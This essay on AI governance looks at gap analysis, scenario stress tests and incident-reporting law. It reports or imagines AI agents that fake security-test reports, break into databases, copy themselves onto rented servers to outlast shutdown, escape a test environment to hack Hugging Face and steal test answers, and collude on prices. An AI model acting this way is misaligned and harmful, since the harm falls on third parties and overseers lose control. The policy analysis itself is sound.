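Liu and Maas argue that AI governance needs more problem-finding, which they distinguish from problem-solving. Solving a problem means taking it as given and looking for the best answer, while finding problems means asking what else could go wrong or whether people have framed the issue badly.

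Given a hazard, gap analysis finds legal problems that nobody had noticed, such as a traffic act that does not apply to a robot, but it does much less to find the hazards themselves. This would be fine if another group reliably found the hazards and passed them on. The danger is that a government treats the gap analysis as a search for hazards, gets a short list of legal repairs, and concludes that there is nothing else to worry about.

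Governments can cause a gap analysis to miss more hazards by demanding strong evidence before a hazard goes on the list. The International AI Safety Report calls the underlying difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on thin evidence may impose useless or harmful measures, but waiting for good evidence may mean waiting until the damage occurs. A gap analysis faces the same dilemma, because somebody has to decide how much evidence a hazard needs before lawyers spend time on it.

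People who want a high standard of evidence have reasonable grounds. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models, he said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean little because there are no past data to check them against. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants regulation to stay as it is until people understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. His test is close to the Productivity Commission's comparison.

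Casper and colleagues collect these statements to argue against the conclusion that some people draw from them. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but object that waiting for it can prevent people from getting it, because companies hold so much of it and have reasons to keep it private or never write it down. They quote a legal guide that warns companies about engineers who describe a design danger in an email, since an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. If companies follow that advice, a reviewer who finds no record of a danger has learned very little about whether the danger exists.

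Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation covers how they go about it, like a rule on nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those rules produce the evidence. They list fifteen aims, including registers of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and duties to report incidents. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the European Union had fully enacted a duty to report incidents.

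A duty to report incidents might prevent no harm in its first year and still give the next gap analysis a much better list of hazards. Australia's Productivity Commission objects that process rules do not directly prevent harm, but that objection does not answer the argument that they can improve later gap analyses. Mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour, which Australia was advised to consider after the Medicare breach, would be one such rule.

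Their case has weaknesses. They compare today's calls for evidence with those of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, and the quotations are strikingly similar. But on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, the people raising the alarm were right. A fair test would include false alarms, where demanding evidence prevented needless effort. They also point out that a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy, by Rishi Bommasani and others, did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. Readers ought to know about those ties, but they do not make the article's argument wrong.

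The two camps also disagree less than the polemics suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", but they too favour registers and incident reports. Casper and colleagues go further mainly in wanting the law to require them, and they consider the cost small. They may be underestimating the cost to companies that don't already do this work, but they are probably right that the worst likely result of a register of very large models is some unnecessary paperwork.

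Process rules do not entirely remove the need for a list of hazards. Casper and colleagues describe their fifteen aims as neutral between risks, but a duty to report "incidents" needs a definition of an incident, and whoever writes it will have only some hazards in mind. A broad definition with examples would cover more unforeseen hazards than a closed list, but it would also produce more useless reports.

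### Lists without end

Defenders of the narrower approach can reply that present harm at least gives a reviewer a place to stop, whereas a list of speculative hazards has no natural end. Ten yes-or-no properties give 1,024 cases, and thirty give more than a billion. Before anyone studied very small particles, size was only one of countless properties that a chemicals law ignored, along with colour and smell. A reviewer who added every conceivable property would never finish, and a government that legislated for every case would regulate many things that turned out to be harmless.

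This is a good argument for being selective, but a much weaker one for selecting by present harm, because a team could use other criteria. It could add a column only when a qualified person has published a mechanism by which the property might cause serious injury, which would include particle size and exclude the day of the week. It could also rank hazards by how bad and how irreversible they would be, and work down the ranking until the money ran out. Either rule would let through some false alarms, but a gap analysis only has to investigate them. Investigating one takes a few weeks of a lawyer's time, whereas regulating one could cost an industry a great deal.

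Speculation can also lead to evidence. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on early research into global warming and the ozone hole, in which scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their predictions led people to look for it.

### What a statute takes for granted

The other reply is a defense of the method against the third premise. A reviewer can identify a statute's assumptions without knowing which future hazard will prove them wrong.

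In the chemicals example, the one-tonne trigger makes sense only if small quantities do little harm, and the "toxic in bulk" trigger makes sense only if a substance is about as dangerous in one form as in another. A lawyer could have written down both assumptions decades before anyone sold a nanomaterial, then asked a chemist whether anything might be harmful in small amounts, or more harmful as a fine dust than as a lump. Reviewers usually start with a hazard and then turn to the law, but here the lawyer would start with the statute and use its assumptions to decide what to ask scientists.

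Rodríguez takes a much older example from the jurist Samuel Pufendorf. A law in Bologna severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets. Read literally, it applied to a surgeon who opened the vein of a person who had collapsed there. The drafters had assumed that people who draw blood are attacking someone. A careful reader could have noticed that assumption without thinking of surgeons, by asking why the drafters cared about blood.

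Alchourrón and Bulygin treat the claim that a property "ought" to be relevant as a value judgement, which seems to put it out of reach of anyone who only reads the law. Rodríguez answers that it can also be a factual claim about the values the lawmakers relied on when they wrote the rule. If they wanted to protect workers' lungs, then by their own standard any property that makes a powder worse for the lungs ought to matter, including properties they had never heard of. He concedes that it is hard to prove what lawmakers would have done had they thought of something, and that lawyers sometimes pass off their own opinions as the lawmakers' intentions. Still, a reviewer who knows a law's purpose has a test for recognising a missing property when a scientist points one out.

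Crootof and Ard's work suggests that this could be practical on a large scale. They argue that new technologies keep raising familiar kinds of legal uncertainty in new settings. If so, the assumptions that fail are likely to be familiar too, such as that a machine has an operator, that an act has a person's intention behind it, or that harm grows with weight. Reviewers could keep a standing list of these assumptions and search the statutes for each one.

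So the third premise is false as it stands. Reading the law can add questions to the list, and some of those questions will lead to hazards that nobody had connected with that law, but reading the law cannot answer them. The chemist still has to know, or find out, that fine particles inflame the lungs. If nobody had looked into this by 1975, the lawyer would have identified an untested assumption but no hazard.

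A list of assumptions can also grow without end. The Bologna law assumed that blood comes from people, that streets are public and that someone will be around to see. Reviewers have to guess which assumptions are likely to fail, and to guess well they need some knowledge of where the technology is going. The technique also needs a statute to work on. If a new capability creates a danger in an area that lawmakers have never touched, there are no triggers to examine, and reviewers will learn of the danger only if somebody tells them.

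## The case for testing law against imagined capabilities

If reviewers learn of new dangers only when somebody reports them, a government can ask people to imagine possible dangers. A scenario stress test is a gap analysis in which reviewers start from an imagined event and check which laws would prevent it or deal with it afterwards. Researchers did something close to this in 2014 for gene drives (genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population), which were then still largely a proposal.

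The writer of a scenario decides the facts that a review of "robots in 2050" would lack, so a lawyer can treat the scenario like a case in court. But the answer holds only for those facts, so a team needs several scenarios and some principle for choosing them.

The Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research body, gave a reason to accept that drawback when it criticised the Productivity Commission's approach. It told the Commission that the approach can work well for traditional technologies but does not account for advanced AI's general-purpose nature or the uncertainty about how its capabilities will develop. If that is right, a list of today's uses is a poor guide to what a model will do in three years.

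### The AI Legislation Stress Test

The main Australian attempt is the AI Legislation Stress Test of August 2025, a survey by Good Ancestors, a charity that works on long-term risks. The survey asked 64 experts whether current government measures were adequate for each of five threats, how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be. *Horizon 2* (2025), the charity's submission to a government consultation on cyber security, sets out the questions and results.

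Moderate harm meant more than nine deaths or more than A$20 million in losses. In the table, "likely" means an expert put the chance at 55% or more, and "high impact" means at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in losses. The examples come from the submission, so they lean towards cyber security.

| Threat | Example | Measures inadequate | Moderate harm likely | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | An agent reports security tests that it never ran | 78% | 71% | 48% |
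| Unauthorised agent actions | An agent doing market research breaks into confidential databases | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download | Users strip out a model's safeguards and use it for hacking | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | A model guides a novice through advanced hacking | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | A model that improves itself changes its code until people cannot control it | 93% | 18% | 74% |

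Few respondents chose the middle ratings. On open-weight misuse, 5% rated the measures moderately adequate and 8% adequate, and on unauthorised agent actions the figures were 9% and 11%, according to the survey's press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025).

The experts were least satisfied with the measures against loss of control, the threat they thought least likely to cause harm soon. A review that started from harms already under way would have begun with unreliable agents and might have run out of time before it got to loss of control. Supporters of scenarios would hope for this result, although the experts may have rated the measures poorly just because the threat frightened them.

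The surveyed experts' top priority was access to dangerous capabilities. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) puts the chance of at least moderate harm from such access at 40–50%, and the damage at 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion a year. It puts the chance of at least moderate harm from loss of control at 10–20%. The survey's method comes from the UK's National Risk Assessment, so losing control of an AI system can be compared with a pandemic. That comparison needs some care because the likelihood is for an event that kills ten people or more, whereas the severity is how bad the experts thought things could get. The chance of a catastrophe must therefore be lower than 10–20% unless nearly every such event would be catastrophic.

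The team concluded that existing regulators should continue to regulate AI in medical devices and aviation, but that nobody was responsible for general-purpose AI. It recommended an Australian AI Act that would impose duties on developers. Greg Sadler, the lead author, compared holding ordinary businesses responsible for a model's hidden faults to telling drivers to install their own airbags.

### What the survey can support

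How far readers can rely on the percentages depends on who the 64 respondents were. The press release describes them as experts in AI and public policy from "top universities, law firms and AI labs", but neither it nor the Strategist article explains how the charity recruited them. If the charity invited people it knew, they probably shared its worries, and if it put out an open call, people without strong worries about AI had less reason to answer.

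Good Ancestors also had a position before it asked its questions. It helps organise Australians for AI Safety, the campaign that issued the press release. *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* shows that, ahead of the 2025 federal election, the campaign was pressing for an AI Safety Institute. Several of the experts quoted in the press release in support of the findings had contributed to the report.

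Selection bias alone would have to be severe to reverse the results. Bringing the 80% for unauthorised agent actions down to half would take more than thirty extra experts, all satisfied with current measures. Small differences mean little, though, since the gap between 80% and 86% is three or four people.

A more serious problem is that a rating of "inadequate" does not identify a flaw in any particular law. The survey asked about government measures, which include funding and staff as well as statutes, but the press release reported that experts found "current laws" inadequate. An expert who thinks no offence covers a break-in by an AI agent would give the same answer as one who thinks the police lack the skills to investigate it. A parliamentary drafter could not act on either answer without knowing which law fails and which wording is at fault.

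Other work makes legal findings that anyone can check against the statute. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* compares the text of the Act with the way agents behave. The Act names particular attacks that providers of AI systems must guard against, such as corrupted training data, but not prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. The Stress Test team comes close to such a finding in The Strategist, noting that Australia's critical infrastructure law covers AI infrastructure only if it serves the government or other critical infrastructure. That condition is a trigger for the law, and *Cyber Security Legislative Package* offers a matching fix, which is to add AI systems and models to the definition of a protected data asset.

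The scenarios have held up better than the percentages. Ten months after Good Ancestors described an agent that breaks into a database while doing market research, an OpenAI agent on a research task got into the Medicare portal. The charity had also warned that cybercrime offences might fail in such a case, because the agent does the act and no person has the guilty intention. A government department had therefore been told of both the hazard and the likely gap in August 2025, and officials took up the question in September 2026. The charity was drawing on existing evidence, since it cited laboratory tests in which agents had ignored instructions in pursuit of a goal, but its warning still came well before the official review.

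### The UK regulators' four futures

British regulators also used scenarios, and reached a much calmer conclusion. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK's regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. On 31 March 2026 it published *The Future of Agentic AI*, a foresight paper on AI agents.

The Forum picked two uncertainties, how capable agents become and how widely people adopt them, and crossed them to get four futures:

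- scarce simple agents (low capability, low adoption)
- agents "just good enough to be everywhere" (low capability, high adoption)
- agents in waiting (high capability, low adoption)
- ubiquitous agents (high capability, high adoption).

Specialists from the four regulators then met in a workshop to look for places where their powers overlapped or conflicted. The Forum added desk research and responses to a public call for views.

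The Forum's review looks at the "medium-term" and gives no dates. Because it is tied to a level of capability, it will not go out of date if progress is faster than expected, as a review that looks three years ahead would. But somebody has to notice when agents reach that level, and the Forum did not say what would count as high capability.

All four regulators agreed that existing law applies to agents, and that a firm remains responsible for complying with it however independently its agent acts. The paper illustrates this with a retailer's shopping assistant that recommends products, takes payments and arranges refunds. Data protection law applies once the assistant handles personal data. Financial rules may apply if it recommends store credit, and consumer law may apply if it affects a customer's refund. If it searches more than one website for a customer, it could count as a search engine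 under the Online Safety Act, and its provider would then have to assess the risk of users encountering illegal content.

The Forum did find that when many agents deal with one another, it may be hard to work out which firm is responsible for an error or where a customer should complain. In simulations, agents have also jointly kept prices high without being told to, which is awkward for regulators used to looking for an agreement between people.

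These findings are useful, but the shopping assistant is a modest extension of what shops already do. The highest of the paper's five levels of autonomy is an "autonomous actor" that manages resources and improves itself with little human help. The Forum called that level largely theoretical and did not work out how the law would apply to it. It also arranged its findings by topic, so a reader cannot tell whether any law that works while simple agents are rare would fail once they are common. And it left out risks beyond the four regulators' remits, so it would miss a hazard that no regulator covers.

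The Stress Test applied little law to its demanding scenarios. The Forum covered a good deal of law, but its scenarios were mild. Applying the ordinary procedure to a demanding scenario takes only a few pages.

### An agent that rents its own servers

Suppose a small online shop in Leeds gives an AI agent its company card and one instruction, to keep the business running. One night the shop's hosting company warns of a long outage. The agent rents servers from three other companies, pays with the card, and copies itself onto all of them so that one copy can take over if another fails. It copies its software, its passwords and the stock list, but no customer records. The owner is on holiday and has not approved any of this.

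In a briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library noted that the UK had no AI-specific legislation and regulated AI through the laws that apply in each setting where people use it.

The shop owes the three hosting companies their rent, because a court would probably treat it as the customer. It has no clear duty to anyone else. The four regulators' regimes all apply to agents in principle, but this agent has used no personal data, sold no financial product, run no search service and misled no consumer. If the copies later damage somebody's property, the victim might sue the shop for carelessness, but that would not prevent the damage. The company that developed the underlying model has no statutory duty to stop it copying itself.

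**What would trigger one?** The easiest way to find out is to change one fact at a time.

| Change to the story | Law and trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copies customers' addresses as well | UK GDPR: personal data | The shop must protect the data and use no more than it needs |
| It uses a stolen password instead of paying | Computer Misuse Act 1990: a person who knows that the access is unauthorised | Probably no offender, unless somebody at the shop knew |
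| It signs up under a false name | Fraud Act 2006: a person who acts dishonestly, for gain or to cause loss | Probably no offender |
| The copies multiply and disrupt a hosting company | Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018: a substantial effect on a larger provider's service | The hosting company must report the disruption |

Two of the four triggers require a person to have a particular state of mind, and no person here has it. In the original story, the agent paid the hosting companies, so they consented and there was no break-in to prosecute.

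The owner would find out when the card statement arrived, but the hosting companies would see only three ordinary sales. If the agent sends its requests to a model on the developer's computers, the developer could notice the same account calling from four places. If it runs on an open-weight model, the copies include the model itself, so the developer would see nothing. None of them would have to tell the government. The Lords briefing cites a study for the government by RAND Europe, a research organisation, which suggested that governments consider mandatory reporting of such events. Reporting rules can work across borders. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026.

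The owner could act by cancelling the card and the contracts. A hosting company could suspend the account if its terms allowed, but it has no reason to investigate a customer who pays on time. A developer that hosts the model could cut off the agent's access, but nobody can recall an open-weight copy. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but it had no statutory basis at the time, and testing was still voluntary in August 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, has proposed making cloud companies liable for AI systems that escape human control and run on their machines, which would at least give hosting companies a reason to check.

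This is a legal gap only if the copies are hard to stop, because only then does the law's silence give an unsuitable result. An owner who comes home to a working website and a £90 bill has no complaint, and a law against what happened would be a nuisance. But suppose the copies sell small programming jobs online and pay for their own servers from an account the owner has never heard of. Cancelling the owner's card would not stop them, and the people who could stop them do not know they exist. A lawyer can conclude that this is a gap without any view on how likely it is, but deciding whether to legislate requires one.

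### Does the choice of scenario decide the result?

Critics can fairly point out that each of these exercises produced the result its author was in a position to find. A charity that wanted an AI Act chose threats that no single regulator handles, defined each by the harm it does, and found that experts thought the country was unprepared. Four regulators chose a shop assistant whose work falls within their powers, and concluded that their powers apply to it. The story of the shop in Leeds is open to the same criticism, because it leaves out customer records, which would have made data protection law apply.

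The best reply is that the choice of scenarios matters much less when a test finds a gap than when it does not. A single scenario that no existing law handles proves that a gap exists, regardless of who wrote it or why, whereas a scenario that the law handles well proves nothing about other scenarios. The objection therefore weakens the regulators' reassurance more than it would weaken a charity's warning, provided that the charity had traced its scenarios through the statutes. The Stress Test did not do that, so this reply only partly defends it.

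A biased choice of scenarios can still waste effort by steering reviewers to one kind of gap. A team can guard against this by choosing varied scenarios. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) places events along two axes, severity and persistence, where persistence means how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. The £90 bill is low on both. The copies that earn their own rent are high on persistence even if they have hurt nobody yet, and a team that tests both versions will see where the law becomes inadequate.

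A legal gap analysis can also draw its threats from a list that somebody else compiled. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to systems that pursue unintended goals. A random selection of ten of those risks would be hard to rig. Reviewers who worry that an assumption about AI progress is driving the answers can vary the assumption and see whether the answers change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* did this in mid-2026 by asking forecasters about harms under specified scenarios for AI progress. The Stress Test offers its threats, scenarios and method to any agency that wants to repeat the exercise, which is the right response to doubts about who ran it.

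### Vivid scenarios and dull ones

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to believe, even though each added event makes the whole scenario less likely. Suppose an agent must copy itself, hide the copies, earn money and resist shutdown, and has an even chance at each step if it completes the ones before. Its chance of completing all four is about 6%. Ministers who have just read this scenario may well think it more likely than the harm described in a vague warning about weak passwords, and spend accordingly.

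People who work in the field share this concern. Cybersecurity Dive reported on a survey in which experts urged policymakers not to dwell on AI's unique capabilities, because ordinary security failures would probably be the biggest cause of problems, including loss-of-control scenarios and model theft. The Stress Test gives mixed evidence on whether vivid threats crowd out ordinary ones. Its respondents rated the least dramatic of the five threats, agents that make mistakes and cover them up, as the most likely to do harm. Yet their top policy priority was the threat that includes bioweapons, which shows that vivid threats draw attention. That priority may still have been right, since they also expected this threat to do far more damage.

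Pairing every vivid scenario with an ordinary one that has the same legal gap is a sensible precaution. For the Leeds agent, the ordinary version is an employee who rents a server for a project, leaves the firm, and is forgotten while the server runs for four years on an old password. Here too, nobody is required to keep track of what is running in the firm's name, and the hosting company sees only a paying customer. A rule requiring firms to keep a list of their rented machines would help in both cases, and lawmakers could justify it by the ordinary case alone.

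That works only as far as the two cases overlap. A forgotten server does not look for paid work to cover its hosting fees, and the shop's list would not include a machine the shop did not know it had. To deal with that part of the scenario, lawmakers would have to impose duties on the hosting companies or the model's developer, based on something that had not yet happened.

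## The case for laws that adapt instead of predicting

Legislators seldom impose duties because of something that has not yet happened, and supporters of adaptive regulation think legislators rarely need to. They argue that no review, whether it starts from present uses or imagined events, can list every future hazard. They want governments instead to make sure they hear about new dangers early and can change their rules quickly in response.

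### Collingridge's dilemma

The case for adaptive laws usually starts with David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but don't yet know enough about its effects to say what they should change. By the time they know, too many people depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of cars in 1908, when it would have been easy to alter how people built and used them, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

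If Collingridge's dilemma always held, every gap analysis would come too early to identify the hazards or too late to deal with them easily. He advised putting less effort into forecasting and more into keeping decisions reversible, so that people could correct their mistakes.

Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but doesn't always apply. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, notes that new technologies often do harm in old ways. Officials don't have to understand a new engine to know how its exhaust will affect people's lungs. Civil aviation and nuclear power also have better safety records than many people expected, partly because engineers built in several layers of backup. But the article also identifies risks that remain hard to manage, including those from "diffuse, expansive, and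 weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI models.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive rules as the default for any emerging technology, because regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) makes a similar case for AI and criticises "one-and-done" provisions.

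### Four ways to catch an unlisted hazard

Suppose a software update leads the grocery robots to save power by driving close behind one another, and forty of them form a convoy that blocks a pavement and strands a wheelchair user. No reviewer had listed convoys as a risk, but adaptive laws use four main mechanisms to catch such hazards.

An incident reporting duty requires companies to tell a regulator about harmful or alarming events. Each delivery firm might dismiss its own convoy as a fluke, but a regulator that hears from every firm can see the pattern. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced ("frontier") models, gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California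 State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate allows 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Regular reviews make officials reconsider a law at set times, even if nothing dramatic has happened. A review might catch a convoy problem that had caused only complaints. California's SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year (Governor of California, 2025).

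Some laws also let a regulator change a trigger or add a duty without new legislation, so a rule on the spacing of robots could follow within weeks. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The European Commission can change that figure, and can designate a model below it that the Commission considers equally capable. California's law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and, for most duties, have annual revenue above $500 million, according to a comparison by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The state's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature to change who is covered. *Rulemaking authority* (2026), a section published by the New York State Senate, gives that state's new AI office more freedom, letting it consider additional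 reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency.

The last device is a general duty to assess risk, which requires the company to look for dangers itself. The robot maker would have to test its update before release and might find the convoys in a simulation. The AI Act imposes such a duty on providers of the most powerful models, who must assess and reduce systemic risks. Under SB 53, which is less demanding, large developers write their own safety frameworks and send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. LawAI points out that the summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so a developer that looks less carefully has less to disclose.

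*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 mainly as a source of evidence for later rules, much as Casper and colleagues defend process regulation. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose information that the state can check. This approach works only if companies must report the events that lawmakers most need to know about.

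### Did anyone have to report the July 2026 escape?

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) then examined whether the law had required OpenAI to report it.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, so they did not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and an incident must meet every condition in the table to qualify.

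| Condition | Did the July event meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | Possibly. The models got round their restrictions and stole the answers to a test, but they may simply have used every means they had. |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour | Arguably. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, but apparently did not plan for an attack on a real company. |
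| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. |

Arnold and Llerena conclude that the state laws arguably did not require a report. New York's law was not yet in force. LawAI raises another doubt about California's reporting duty, which covers only incidents involving a model above the 10^26 threshold. Public information does not confirm that the model mainly responsible was above it. Even if the duty applied, OpenAI would have had to give only the date, the reason the incident qualified, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description.

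The EU's duty to report serious incidents has a different weakness, which is that its drafters did not adapt the definition of "serious incident" to general-purpose models. They first wrote the AI Act for AI systems with a particular purpose, and added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI found that only harm to property could plausibly apply, and that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so the Act, read literally, probably did not require a report.

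The Commission reads the duty to report serious incidents more broadly. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and give the example of a model copying itself out of a secure environment. LawAI argues that this reading can also cover a model that attacks somebody else, and finds it persuasive because the duty exists to keep regulators informed. However, the guidelines do not bind courts or companies.

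It was also unclear whether the Act applied to the models. The Act covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI thinks that Sol's involvement probably brought the incident within the Act, and that a report would then have had to cover the unreleased model too. If the unreleased model had acted alone, the duty to report might not have applied.

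OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office, but it did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare breach. Gao (2026) reports in the Chinese business daily Yicai that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July event from a company's blog post.

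The reporting duties had ordinary gaps because their drafters mostly chose events that injure people or damage things. A stress test could have exposed these gaps before SB 53 passed. A lawyer could have checked in an afternoon whether any of the four categories covered a model that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody.

Supporters of reporting duties reply that the triggers should be improved. LawAI recommends that California require frontier developers to report certain observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not they cause harm. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's models and include near misses, and the state's Office of Emergency Services could add new categories of reportable events. LawAI also proposes a catch-all for any other incident that the developer believes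 has a material bearing on public safety, public health or national security.

The catch-all is the best answer to unlisted hazards because nobody has to describe the event beforehand, but it works only if the developer recognises the danger and admits it. LawAI suggests that the EU consider offering protection from sanctions to those who report, as aviation regulators do. This would encourage honesty but give up some of the deterrent effect of fines. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals for incident reporting differ, and sometimes conflict, in their design and goals. Relying on voluntary reporting is riskier still, as governments found when they asked makers of nanomaterials for information.

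### How fast the law adapted

California's response shows how much depends on who has the power to change a rule. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations, published two months later, include wider incident reporting, independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

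By 1 December, four lawmakers had drafted bills and Newsom was planning another executive order (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, had promised "full incident reporting". But more than four months after OpenAI's announcement, the definition of a critical safety incident had not changed. SB 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise equivalent federal reporting rules by regulation. LawAI proposed letting the office add categories of incident, which would have made a faster fix possible.

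This is quick for a legislature, and a supporter of adaptive regulation could fairly say that the July event led to better proposals than any review had. But SB 53's own mechanisms contributed little to the response. California learned of the event from the companies' public statements and then had to amend the law through the ordinary legislative process.

The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen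 (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this remark new in connection with actual incidents.

A regulator also needs staff to read and understand the reports. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Flexible powers carry a risk because officials can use them to loosen a rule as well as tighten it, with less scrutiny than a legislature would give. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* lists insufficient oversight among the risks of the approach it proposes.

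### When the first incident is the disaster

Learning from incidents works only if people survive them and can repair the damage. Suppose officials need to see three serious incidents before they understand a new danger and fix the rules. If one incident in a thousand is catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe among the first three is about 0.3%. If one in twenty is catastrophic, the chance is about 14% (1 − 0.95^3). Waiting for incidents is sensible at the lower rate but reckless at the higher one, and nobody knows the rate for a hazard that has not been identified.

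Kolt (2024) argues that policymakers have to anticipate extreme events from AI as well as deal with present harms, and cites COVID-19 as an example of the harm that overlooking such events can cause. In the success stories that *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes, regulators usually acted after pollution had spread and then caught up. The paper concedes that this counts as success only because nature did not suddenly collapse in the meantime.

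One reply from supporters is that disasters often resemble smaller failures. Airlines and regulators track minor failures closely and learn from them without waiting for a crash, and the July escape was a warning that did fairly little harm. This argument is persuasive for hazards that build up through visible failures, but not for a system that behaves well until it is in a position to do great damage, because there would be no earlier failures to learn from.

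Supporters of adaptive laws can also point out that regulators can require risk assessments and use shutdown powers before an incident occurs. California's recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This power could prevent an unprecedented disaster, but only because people had already imagined it. For extreme risks, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that regulators first specify what they are worried about and then plan with scenarios, so its version of adaptive regulation includes some prediction.

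Collingridge's advice about reversible decisions requires less foresight. Nobody can recall a model's weights once the public has downloaded them, and a government can know this without knowing what might go wrong with the model. It could require a developer to offer a powerful new model through its own servers for six months before publishing the weights, so that people could find unexpected hazards while the developer could still withdraw it. The delay would hurt researchers and small firms that rely on open-weight models, and six months might be too short for some hazards to appear. The rule would also not help if a model escaped before its developer released it.

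## Did the nanomaterial reviews find the risks that mattered?

Nanomaterials contain particles, fibres or layers that measure between about 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one direction (100 nanometres is roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair). At that size, a familiar substance may become stronger or more reactive and may travel further into the body. Manufacturers are interested in these changes, but toxicologists worry that they could cause harm.

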